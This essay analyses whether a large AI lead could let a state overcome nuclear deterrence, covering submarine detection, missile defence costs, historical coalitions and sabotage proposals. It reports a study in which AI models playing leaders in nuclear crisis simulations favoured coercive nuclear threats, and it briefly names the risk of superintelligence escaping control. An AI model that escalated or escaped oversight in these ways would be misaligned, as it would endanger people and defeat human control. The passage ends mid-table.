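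If defenders can routinely stop several hundred drones a night with interceptors that cost less than the drones, simple drones will lose most of their value as a way for weaker states to offset a stronger state's advantages. Routinely stopping large ballistic missile attacks with interceptors cheaper than the missiles would matter more, but nobody has come close to doing that.

None of the four conflicts provides a case of a weaker state doing better after adopting open models, so they do not show that open models in particular help the weak. Ukraine's drones still depend on pilots, and the Houthis closed the Red Sea route to most large shipping companies with weapons that needed no advanced AI. The Houthis' success owed more to geography and cheap hardware than to AI, and an AI leader could not remove those advantages just by having better models. It could try to occupy the coast from which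 the weapons were launched, which the United States never attempted in Yemen.

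## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive a large AI lead

Drones and mines can inflict heavy losses on the leading state, but they probably could not stop it from destroying a weaker state. Nuclear weapons could stop it, as long as enough of them would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. A leader that could remove this second-strike capability could threaten the existence of Russia or China, not just defeat their armies abroad.

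Nuclear states protect their missiles in several ways. Silos are underground launch tubes of reinforced concrete. Satellites can locate them, so their owners rely on the silos' strength and on launching before an attack lands. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and can hide or keep moving. Ballistic missile submarines can stay under water for months and fire without surfacing. The United States has silos, bombers and, according to the Hoover Institution, fourteen of these submarines. Britain has only submarines. Russia and China use mobile launchers, which Winter-Levy thinks Americans would not tolerate on their own highways.

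On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy and Lalwani examined the three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), cutting its commanders off from their forces, and intercepting what they launch. They think AI would help with all three but would probably not make any of them certain to work. They are much less confident of this if AI goes from below human ability to far above it within months.

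### Finding and destroying the weapons

Silos have become much easier to destroy, even without AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons had made hardening less effective and better sensors had made concealment harder. They calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 80 per cent by 2017. If an attacker had fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and the chances were independent, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about 8 in 2017, whose missiles could still destroy eight cities.

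A state could also launch its silo-based missiles before the attacking warheads arrived. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. But Pimpale points out that a submarine near the coast could hit most targets in about 10 minutes, and an earlier study by Lieber and Press estimated that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to take in the warning and respond.

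In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are easy targets, but in a crisis they would disperse them. AI could help find the dispersed launchers, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training a recognition system.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an attacker who finds a launcher must still pass its position to a weapon, which needs time to get there. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the missile arrived in 10 minutes, the area would be about 310 square kilometres, and roads would narrow the search further. Warheads that could change course on new information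 would remove much of the protection that movement provides. The launcher's owner could respond with netting over roads, dummy launchers and tunnels, none of which requires advanced AI.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for them, but submarines have grown quieter while shipping has made the oceans noisier. Nuclear-powered submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear, so they patrol near home, where mines, aircraft and other submarines protect them. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than off an enemy's, so they help a state protect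 its submarines more than they help an enemy hunt them.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve submarine detection, and only gradually. But an article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

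During the Cold War, the United States came close to being able to track every Soviet missile submarine. Soviet submarines once had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and American seabed microphones picked them up there. A commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said his staff knew where all the Soviet missile submarines were. Winter-Levy accepts that the Navy tracked them well but doubts it could ever have destroyed them all. The Soviet Union later built quieter boats, and the American attack submarine fleet shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

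Stefanick's forecast assumes that sensors and data processing will improve at about the same pace in the United States, Russia and China. A large AI lead would mean that they did not. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, that would produce a century's worth of progress, fifty years more than the newest American submarines would otherwise have faced by the end of their planned service late this century.

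Submarines change far more slowly than that. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. A navy could add decoys and noise-makers much sooner, but it could not redesign its fleet in time.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

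Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of destroying all ten. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would face about a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. To cut that risk to 5 per cent, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each submarine.

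The chances of destroying each submarine may not be independent. A new detection method might work against every submarine of a given type or against none, in which case the chance of destroying all ten could be as high as 95 per cent. A surprise attack in peacetime would also have to find fewer submarines, because most navies keep only some of theirs at sea. If only two were on patrol, a 95 per cent chance against each would give a 90 per cent chance of destroying both. The figure of 200 warheads is too high for China's submarines, which carry twelve missiles each, though twelve warheads could still kill millions of people.

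Other weapons would bring the odds of destroying the whole arsenal back down. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 dispersed mobile launchers would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for when such a gamble would pay. The prize must be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from carrying out the strike. Suppose D is 100 and I is 5, in whatever units the government uses to measure gains and losses.

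| Chance of success | Smallest prize that justifies a strike |
|---|---|
| 60% | 75 |
| 90% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 6.1 |

With a 60 per cent chance of success, winning would have to be worth three-quarters as much as avoiding nuclear devastation for the gamble to be worthwhile. At 99 per cent, a much smaller gain would be enough. The formula assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting. A government that expected its rival to gain the same ability next year would have more reason to gamble now.

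Strategists disagree about whether a partly successful strike would be worth anything. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could ruin the United States. American governments have long pursued "damage limitation" instead, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. The answer depends on what a particular leader would risk for a particular goal, so no formula can settle the disagreement.

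### Cutting off the commanders

An attacker might not have to destroy a state's nuclear weapons if it could prevent the order to fire from being given or received. The American network for warning of attacks and sending launch orders consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Lalwani says many parts of it are already vulnerable.

AI would probably do most to weaken a nuclear deterrent through hacking. Much of the software in nuclear systems is old, and AI is already good at finding flaws. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that arsenals may still resist an AGI because the bombs need no computer and the weapons are not networked. This argument is weaker for the system that carries launch orders, and they accept that an AGI might get into it.

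An attacker would risk discovery if it tested its malware on the real network, and the victim might take the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would instead have to rely on a model of the network built from whatever its spies had learned.

Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the crew what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, can pass on launch authority if the leadership is dead, though accounts differ on how automatic it is. Pimpale estimates that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by about 10 minutes. He expects submarines to be easier to cut off than silos, because cheap buried cables can connect silos to their commanders.

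The delay would matter only if the attacker could use it to destroy the remaining weapons, so a cyberattack would help a disarming strike but could not replace one.

### Shooting down what is left

A long-range missile travels through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, which gives a defender less than 30 minutes to detect it, predict its path and hit it. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to about 96 per cent, but there would be enough for only eleven warheads, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be about 63 per cent. A single surviving submarine could launch many more than eleven warheads.

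Attackers can also add decoys, which cost much less than interceptors and look like warheads in space, where there is no air to slow the lighter objects. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but rivals could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt its training data. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's small arsenal would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

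Even if a state had a perfect missile shield, its enemies could try to deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of kilometres to a coastal city, and a desperate state might smuggle a bomb into a port. Pimpale doubts Poseidon would get through, because sonar and ordinary torpedoes could protect the most important harbours.

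### Pimpale's argument about costs

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that nobody can carry out a disarming strike today, but he thinks the main obstacle is money. In AI Frontiers, he proposes using AI to design and build several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and the faint wakes of submarines. Other satellites would search with lasers, which he says can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missiles that survived.

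His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the defender and the attacker spend, and which also matters for drones and the weapons that shoot them down. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million. The defender then spends $10 for every dollar its enemy spends, and the enemy can overwhelm it by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would spend only 10 cents per dollar.

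That example requires the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

His evidence on labour supports a smaller saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could eventually do most of this work. But even if both cost nothing, the other 31 to 51 per cent would remain, so the total would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

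Some of it might. The prices of parts also include other companies' engineering costs. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand. Much of the price comes from testing a device that sells in small numbers, so mass production would make it cheaper even without AI.

In his longer Substack post, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion. The figure depends heavily on cheaper launches and on interceptors costing about a tenth of what a 1988 US government estimate implied, adjusted for inflation.

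| Assumptions | Launch | Interceptors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's forecast: $100 per kilogram to orbit, $100,000 per interceptor | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Current launch price of $1,600 per kilogram, forecast interceptor price | $160 billion | $10 billion | $170 billion |
| Current launch price, interceptor price from the 1988 estimate | $160 billion | $88–147 billion | $248–307 billion |

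A country that spends more than $900 billion a year on defence could afford even the highest total. But most of the difference comes from launch prices, which depend more on reusable rockets than on AI.

A more serious problem is that an interceptor in orbit can reach a missile only if it is nearby at the right moment. Pimpale estimates that it takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place. At his forecast price of $200,000 each, including launch, every extra missile in a salvo would cost the defender another $2 billion. No plausible missile costs that much, so the cost ratio would still heavily favour the retaliating side.

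Ground-based interceptors seem to support his argument better. He expects AI to cut their price from about $70 million to $3 million and to let each carry many small "kill vehicles", the parts that hit warheads. If each interceptor carried ten, a kill vehicle would cost $300,000. If kill vehicles were no more accurate than today's, a defender would use four against each warhead, spending $9.6 million to stop a missile with eight warheads. The Trident missiles on American submarines cost about $30 million each, so the defender could spend less than the attacker.

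The calculation depends heavily on construction costs, however. An interceptor silo costs about $21 million, and Pimpale does not expect AI to make silos much cheaper. If every interceptor needed its own silo, stopping the same missile would cost about $77 million. He suggests putting several interceptors in each silo. Decoys would raise the cost again.

Pimpale acknowledges most of these uncertainties. He thinks mass production is the largest, because factory workers learn much of what they know on the job, and AI may not be able to supply that knowledge. He also expects physical experiments to limit how much AI can speed up research. He estimates that making submarines findable would take two to four years and building the missile defence three to five. The leader would need to stay far enough ahead throughout, and its rival's costs would have to stay high. A rival only a few months behind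 in AI, as China was in late 2026, would get cheaper missiles too.

### How a threatened state could respond

A state's rivals might not notice if it improved the software that analyses the images and sonar recordings it already collects, and Winter-Levy thinks a dangerous gap could open this way without warning. But Pimpale regards missile defence as essential to overcoming nuclear deterrence, since some weapons will always escape the first strike. A state could not hide thousands of new interceptors, so the threatened state would have several years to react.

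The simplest response for a lagging state is to build more weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 and could have 1,000 by 2030. China has also built more than 300 new silos, and an attacker would have to hit every one, including any that were empty. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while, but that the lagging state would eventually pay more to build each silo than the leader would pay to destroy it.

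A state could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack. China and Russia have both moved in this direction. It costs little, but sensors can produce false alarms. In 1980 the American national security adviser was told that hundreds of missiles were on their way, and he was about to call the president when a second call corrected the report. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was an error. Shorter warning times would leave officials less time to recognize such errors.

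Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces than states that trust it. If he is right, an AI lead could make accidental war more likely long before it made a disarming strike possible.

Technology would also help the side hiding its nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point to better deception, warning of attack and communication with forces. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute argues that China and Russia are already building defences that will end the American Navy's freedom to operate in their home waters. If the United States held the AI lead, it would need that freedom to attack their submarines.

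A state that no longer trusted its missiles might threaten to explode bombs on its own soil. Goldstein and Salib imagine a hidden stockpile that could disrupt the world's climate and that no missile defence could stop. Pimpale considers bombs that would produce long-lasting fallout. Most fallout lands near the explosion, so the state would kill far more of its own people than the enemy's, and its neighbours would object strongly. He still estimates that tens of thousands to millions of people in the leading country could die. The threat would be most believable from a government that expected to be destroyed anyway.

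The two sides could instead agree to limit satellites, interceptors or military AI research. But arms-control treaties have usually held when an arms race cost both sides about the same. A leader whose advantage was growing would get better terms by waiting, so it would demand large concessions before signing, such as access to minerals and markets or a larger share of resources in space.

### What a disarmed rival would concede

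Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to give up much. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though they could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted eleven months, and the Western powers defeated it by flying in supplies.

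Winter-Levy attributes American restraint to political limits. Leaders did not think the public would accept an unprovoked attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. He takes this as a reason to doubt that a state leading in AI would launch a disarming strike just because it could.

But the American monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. A state with millions of military robots could stop such an advance, so the episode is poor evidence about a leader with superiority in every kind of weapon.

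The United States tried to preserve its early lead in nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how early nuclear policy focused on doing this by enlarging the stockpile. In 1946 the American government also proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that would have let it keep its bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused the proposal.

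A closer precedent is the Berlin crisis of 1961. By then the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and had discovered that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. A White House aide, Carl Kaysen, drew up a plan for a limited surprise attack to destroy them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that some Soviet weapons would probably hit the United States even if it struck first. Kennedy did not attack, and he accepted the Berlin Wall. The chance that a few Soviet weapons would survive seems to have mattered, although Kennedy also had strong moral objections to killing millions of people.

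States without nuclear weapons have defied nuclear powers too. China sent its army to fight American troops in Korea in 1950, and North Vietnam and the Taliban both outlasted the United States. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change their behaviour, and found in 2013 that nuclear states succeeded no more often than non-nuclear states. They argued that a nuclear threat over a limited goal is hard to believe, because carrying it out would harm the attacker so much in other ways.

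Matthew Kroenig reached a more worrying result in the same year. He studied crises between two nuclear powers and found that the side with the larger arsenal got its way more than half the time, and the other side less than a fifth. The two studies' results differ partly because Kroenig looked only at nuclear opponents and at who won the crisis as a whole. Neither study includes a nuclear state that knew an enemy could disarm it without risk, because no such state has existed.

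That state's position would be worse than China's in 1950. The leader could demand that it give up its remaining weapons and its AI programme, and could destroy both if the state refused. Accurate warheads might also make the threat easier to believe. Pimpale estimates that very small nuclear weapons could reduce the deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. Lieber and Press (2016) asked how deterrence would work once using nuclear weapons no longer meant suicide and mass slaughter. But the leader would find it harder to use such threats to govern a country or choose its policies, since it would have to carry them out against people whose cooperation it wanted.

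The leader could gain a good deal even if nuclear deterrence held. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers rarely threaten each other over wars in third countries, so a state with AGI could win those wars while its rivals' arsenals remained intact.

### Whether leaders would trust the AI

Lalwani asks what would happen if advisers told the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons. Complete certainty would require the system to have identified every decoy, including ones China had never used before.

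She and Winter-Levy stress that nobody can rehearse such an attack, but a government could still test parts of it. It could check the system's predictions against its own submarines, or against a Chinese submarine it was secretly following. It could also track mobile launchers for months to see whether they returned to base when the AI had predicted. A long record of correct predictions would make new ones much more believable, but it could not show how the system would perform against tricks China was saving for a war.

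Horowitz writes that people often trust a new technology too much at first and may stop looking for its mistakes, then may trust it too little after it has improved. Military organisations are usually cautious, so officers might doubt an AI that was right. The greater danger comes early, when a leader under pressure might accept a confident answer from a system with hidden flaws.

A government might also ask an AI for strategic advice, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some reason for concern about that advice. It had leading AI models, including versions of GPT and Claude, play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models treated nuclear weapons mainly as a way to force the other side to give in. But across 268 cases in which one model took nuclear action, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time and more often escalated in return. The models may have learned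 this view from how people write about war, and a game has no real victims, so the result does not show how they would advise a president. Better models might also judge the risks more accurately. Still, an adviser that expected nuclear threats to work, in a simulation where they mostly failed, would be a poor judge of whether to launch a first strike.

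## Alliances and preventive action before the lead is complete

A state with much better AI than its rivals would probably still need years to build the means to overcome their nuclear deterrents. In that time, other states could unite against it, withhold goods it needs, sabotage its AI projects or bargain for guarantees. These measures would all work best early, but governments might not act early or together, because coalitions against rising powers have often failed.

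### How Qin defeated its rivals one at a time

For more than three centuries, the independent states of ancient China fought, allied and checked one another much as European states later did. Then one of them, Qin, conquered the rest and founded an empire in 221 BC. The political scientist Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), attributes Qin's victory partly to its reforms and partly to its rivals' failure to cooperate.

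Qin was weaker than the other great powers until 356 BC, when it began reforms that let it conscript and tax its whole population and appoint officials on merit. From then on it started 51 of the 95 wars that involved a great power and won 47 of them. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did too little damage to stop its rise.

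Some of Qin's rivals were free-riding, leaving others to fight their common enemy. In 279 BC Qin wanted to invade Chu and asked Zhao, which had a strong army, for peace. Zhao agreed, although Qin was by then clearly the greatest danger to every other state. Qin attacked Zhao in 262 BC and crushed its army two years later.

Other states made separate deals. In 312 BC Qin faced an alliance between Chu and Qi, the two strongest states of the time. Qin's king offered Chu 600 li of territory to leave the alliance, but handed over only 6 after Chu did so. Chu attacked in anger, without help from Qi, and lost badly.

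Fear of Qin also kept its neighbours from uniting. Han and Wei gave up land piece by piece without fighting. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of these wars, thought that states that submitted to Qin would lose territory until nothing remained, and that those that rescued weak neighbours would wear out their own armies.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of the seven states, and Hui thinks the other six together could no longer match it. Yet an alliance under a single general from Wei defeated Qin ten years later. Qin bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and the states never formed another effective one.

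Hui contrasts Qin with Napoleon's France. Qin mostly improved on methods its rivals already used, so for decades it did not look unusually dangerous. Revolutionary France changed so much so quickly that the threat was obvious, and the other powers resisted more strongly.

Qin's rivals had decades of clear warning and still failed to stop it, which weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument that rivals would have time to interfere if AI raised military power only gradually.

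### Coalitions elsewhere in world history

Qin's victory was not a rare exception. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight case studies of international systems outside modern Europe, including Assyria and its neighbours, Persia and the Greek cities, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. One state repeatedly came to dominate anyway. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory that international systems tend towards balance.

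Coalitions sometimes won. About thirty Greek cities defeated Persia's invasion in 480 and 479 BC, although many others submitted or stayed out. Babylonia and the Medes destroyed the Assyrian Empire, but only after a civil war had weakened it.

Efforts to check one power could also help another. Around 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon, then came to dominate the eastern Mediterranean, and in the 160s BC it took away much of Rhodes's territory and trade.

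*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory. It might be consistent with a weak version, in which states do respond to a rising power but their responses need not produce a balance.

Ancient history is an imperfect guide because ancient conquerors gained land and soldiers for the next war and faced no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state today can protect its survival without allies, but if AI removed that protection, the state would have to rely on coalitions like those that failed against Qin.

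### What other states could withhold

If the United States were the leader, a coalition of every other country would be rich enough to pass Davidson's threshold for outgrowing a rival, provided its members traded as one bloc. But by Segal's figures, the coalition would have only about a quarter of the world's computing capacity in large AI clusters, most of it in China.

The coalition could also try to attract AI researchers, many of whom moved to the United States from China, India and Europe. But governments cannot simply order them home, and the researchers' bargaining power would fall as AI took over more of the research.

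Suppliers are the coalition's best asset. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory they use. TSMC needs ASML's lithography machines, and ASML needs mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. While an army gets only a little weaker with each ally that stays away, a single indispensable supplier can stop the supply chain by refusing to take part, so a coalition of suppliers could succeed with very few members.

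For the same reason, the leader would need to win over only those few members, as Qin did with Chu. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection against their neighbours. Washington can also put pressure on ASML, which makes the light source, an essential part of its machines, in San Diego. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to sell its best machines to China expire. So far the United States has used these suppliers against China, and nobody has done the same to the United States.

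A cut-off would also work slowly. Suppose the leader's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If deliveries stopped completely, after one year it would have half the chips it would otherwise have had, and after two years a quarter. It could still run its most capable models on the chips it already owned. The suppliers would lose their largest customers immediately.

This bargaining power will last only until the leader can replace its suppliers. TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, though the factories there still depend on Taiwanese expertise and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. AI that could do the work of ASML's engineers would help the leader develop its own machines sooner, but it would still have to build and test them. Once they worked, a supplier that refused to sell would lose revenue without slowing the leader.

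### What middle powers could ask for

Countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands probably cannot build the best AI themselves, but the leading states want their technology, markets and diplomatic support. These countries could offer to help the United States compete with China. In return, they could ask for guaranteed access to the best American models, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. American AI companies would have reason to support this because it would give them more customers.

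The plan's weakness is that a middle power needs an alternative if Washington refuses. Its only other source of leading AI is China, whose models are somewhat behind. A government that threatened to sell chips to China instead would risk losing American military protection. If enough governments carried out the threat, they might also help China become dominant, as Rhodes and Pergamum helped Rome.

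Middle powers could also demand guarantees for the period after the leader stops needing them, but they would have to do so while it still needs them. For example, if American factories learned to make memory chips in 2033, South Korea could not get much by threatening to withhold its own in 2035.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Even a leader that wanted peace might be unable to reassure its rivals, which scholars call a commitment problem. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and the weaker one would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, so the weaker state can expect 30 from a war and the stronger one 50. If the stronger state offers 35 and keeps 65, both do better than they would by fighting.

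Now suppose the stronger state will have a decisive AI advantage next year. The weaker state would then have no chance of winning, and the stronger state could take back the 35 at no risk. It can promise not to, but nothing would make it keep the promise. A weaker state that expects this will fight now for 30, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

A weaker state has less reason to go to war if it doubts that it will lose everything later. With these numbers, it should accept the deal unless it puts the chance of that loss above about 14 per cent. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that AI can bring a decisive advantage at all, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one to destroy another state. If the rival put each at 50 per cent, given the ones before it, the combined probability would be 12.5 per cent, which is below that threshold.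 On this account, reassurance can prevent a war even if it only partly convinces the rival.

Governments have sometimes attacked to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous weapon, but they have often held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, although China had no bomb to retaliate with. An attack on a nuclear-armed AI leader would be far riskier than any of these. Analysts disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of the range and a 2025 study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

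### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of preventive attack to keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project aimed at dominance, so none would dare start one. Sabotage could mean secretly spoiling a training run or physically damaging data centres.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A government relying on sabotage has to act while the danger is still only a forecast, whereas a missile submarine commander can wait until an attack has happened.

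Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. A better algorithm might also bring a sudden advance without any new construction. A government could therefore miss the project that mattered, or attack one that was harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend letting rivals see more of what happens in data centres. This would help, but a rival that learned enough to judge a project might also learn how to copy it.

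Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter a rival. A rival attacked early can rebuild, because its researchers and copies of its model will usually survive, and one attacked later may have AI good enough to keep the attackers out. Delay might still be enough in a close race. A leader three months ahead would fall three months behind if sabotage delayed it by six, but it would then have the same reason to attack the new leader.

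A missile strike on American data centres would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest agreeing in advance on a ladder of escalating steps, so that neither side mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also suggest putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. However, Katzke and Futerman think a state might be more willing to attack if it believed the fighting would stay limited, so remote data centres could make attacks less deadly but more common.

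In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that stabilising measures would make these threats less dangerous. They also think promises cannot replace deterrence, because states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

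This is a good reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but a weaker one to expect the threat to prevent a race, because each government might hope to hide its project or finish before its rival noticed. The threat would be weakest against a leader already far ahead, since that leader would probably have the best cyberdefences. Middle powers without nuclear weapons could hardly make the threat.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

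In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the best reason for a state to race to superintelligence, the belief that it would give the winner a decisive military advantage, is also the best reason not to. Rivals who share that belief will see the project as a threat to their existence and may attack it.

Only three things could remove that danger. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the state would not need to race either. The state might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres and thousands of workers. Or rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

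Espionage creates a similar problem. If spies can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears. Otherwise, rivals have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly started a military conflict. This is only weak evidence about governments because the players risked nothing.

Winning an AI race would also endanger the winner. A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their own country.

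Katzke and Futerman therefore think each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected its rival to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even very imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

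The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. In Katzke and Futerman's example, this is only one point worse than a race, but they treat it in their argument as a threat to a state's survival. If being left behind meant a loss of 50 points instead, a state would have to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A government that valued winning alone at more than 10 points would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

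Inspectors would also need to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman thought this was feasible in 2024, because such a project would need the largest data centres. But companies now use large data centres both to train their best models and to serve millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder.

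### What could still bind a leader that is ahead

A leader could try to reassure its rivals without giving up its project. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this and identify two general difficulties. A penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. And a government's intentions can change, because elections replace leaders and holding power changes people.

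Spending money to show goodwill would not work, because an aggressive government would spend it just as readily as a peaceful one. The aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a war until its advantage is complete. The commitment has to penalize aggression or make it impossible.

The most promising proposals rely on physical obstacles. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or weapons that switch themselves off outside a permitted area. The second restriction is much easier to check.

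Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how their owner was using them. Two rival blocs could each design one of a pair of these processors, and the chip would lock if the processors' results differed. Inspectors could examine one finished chip in every thousand in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

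| Commitment | What would hold the leader to it | How the leader could escape |
|---|---|---|
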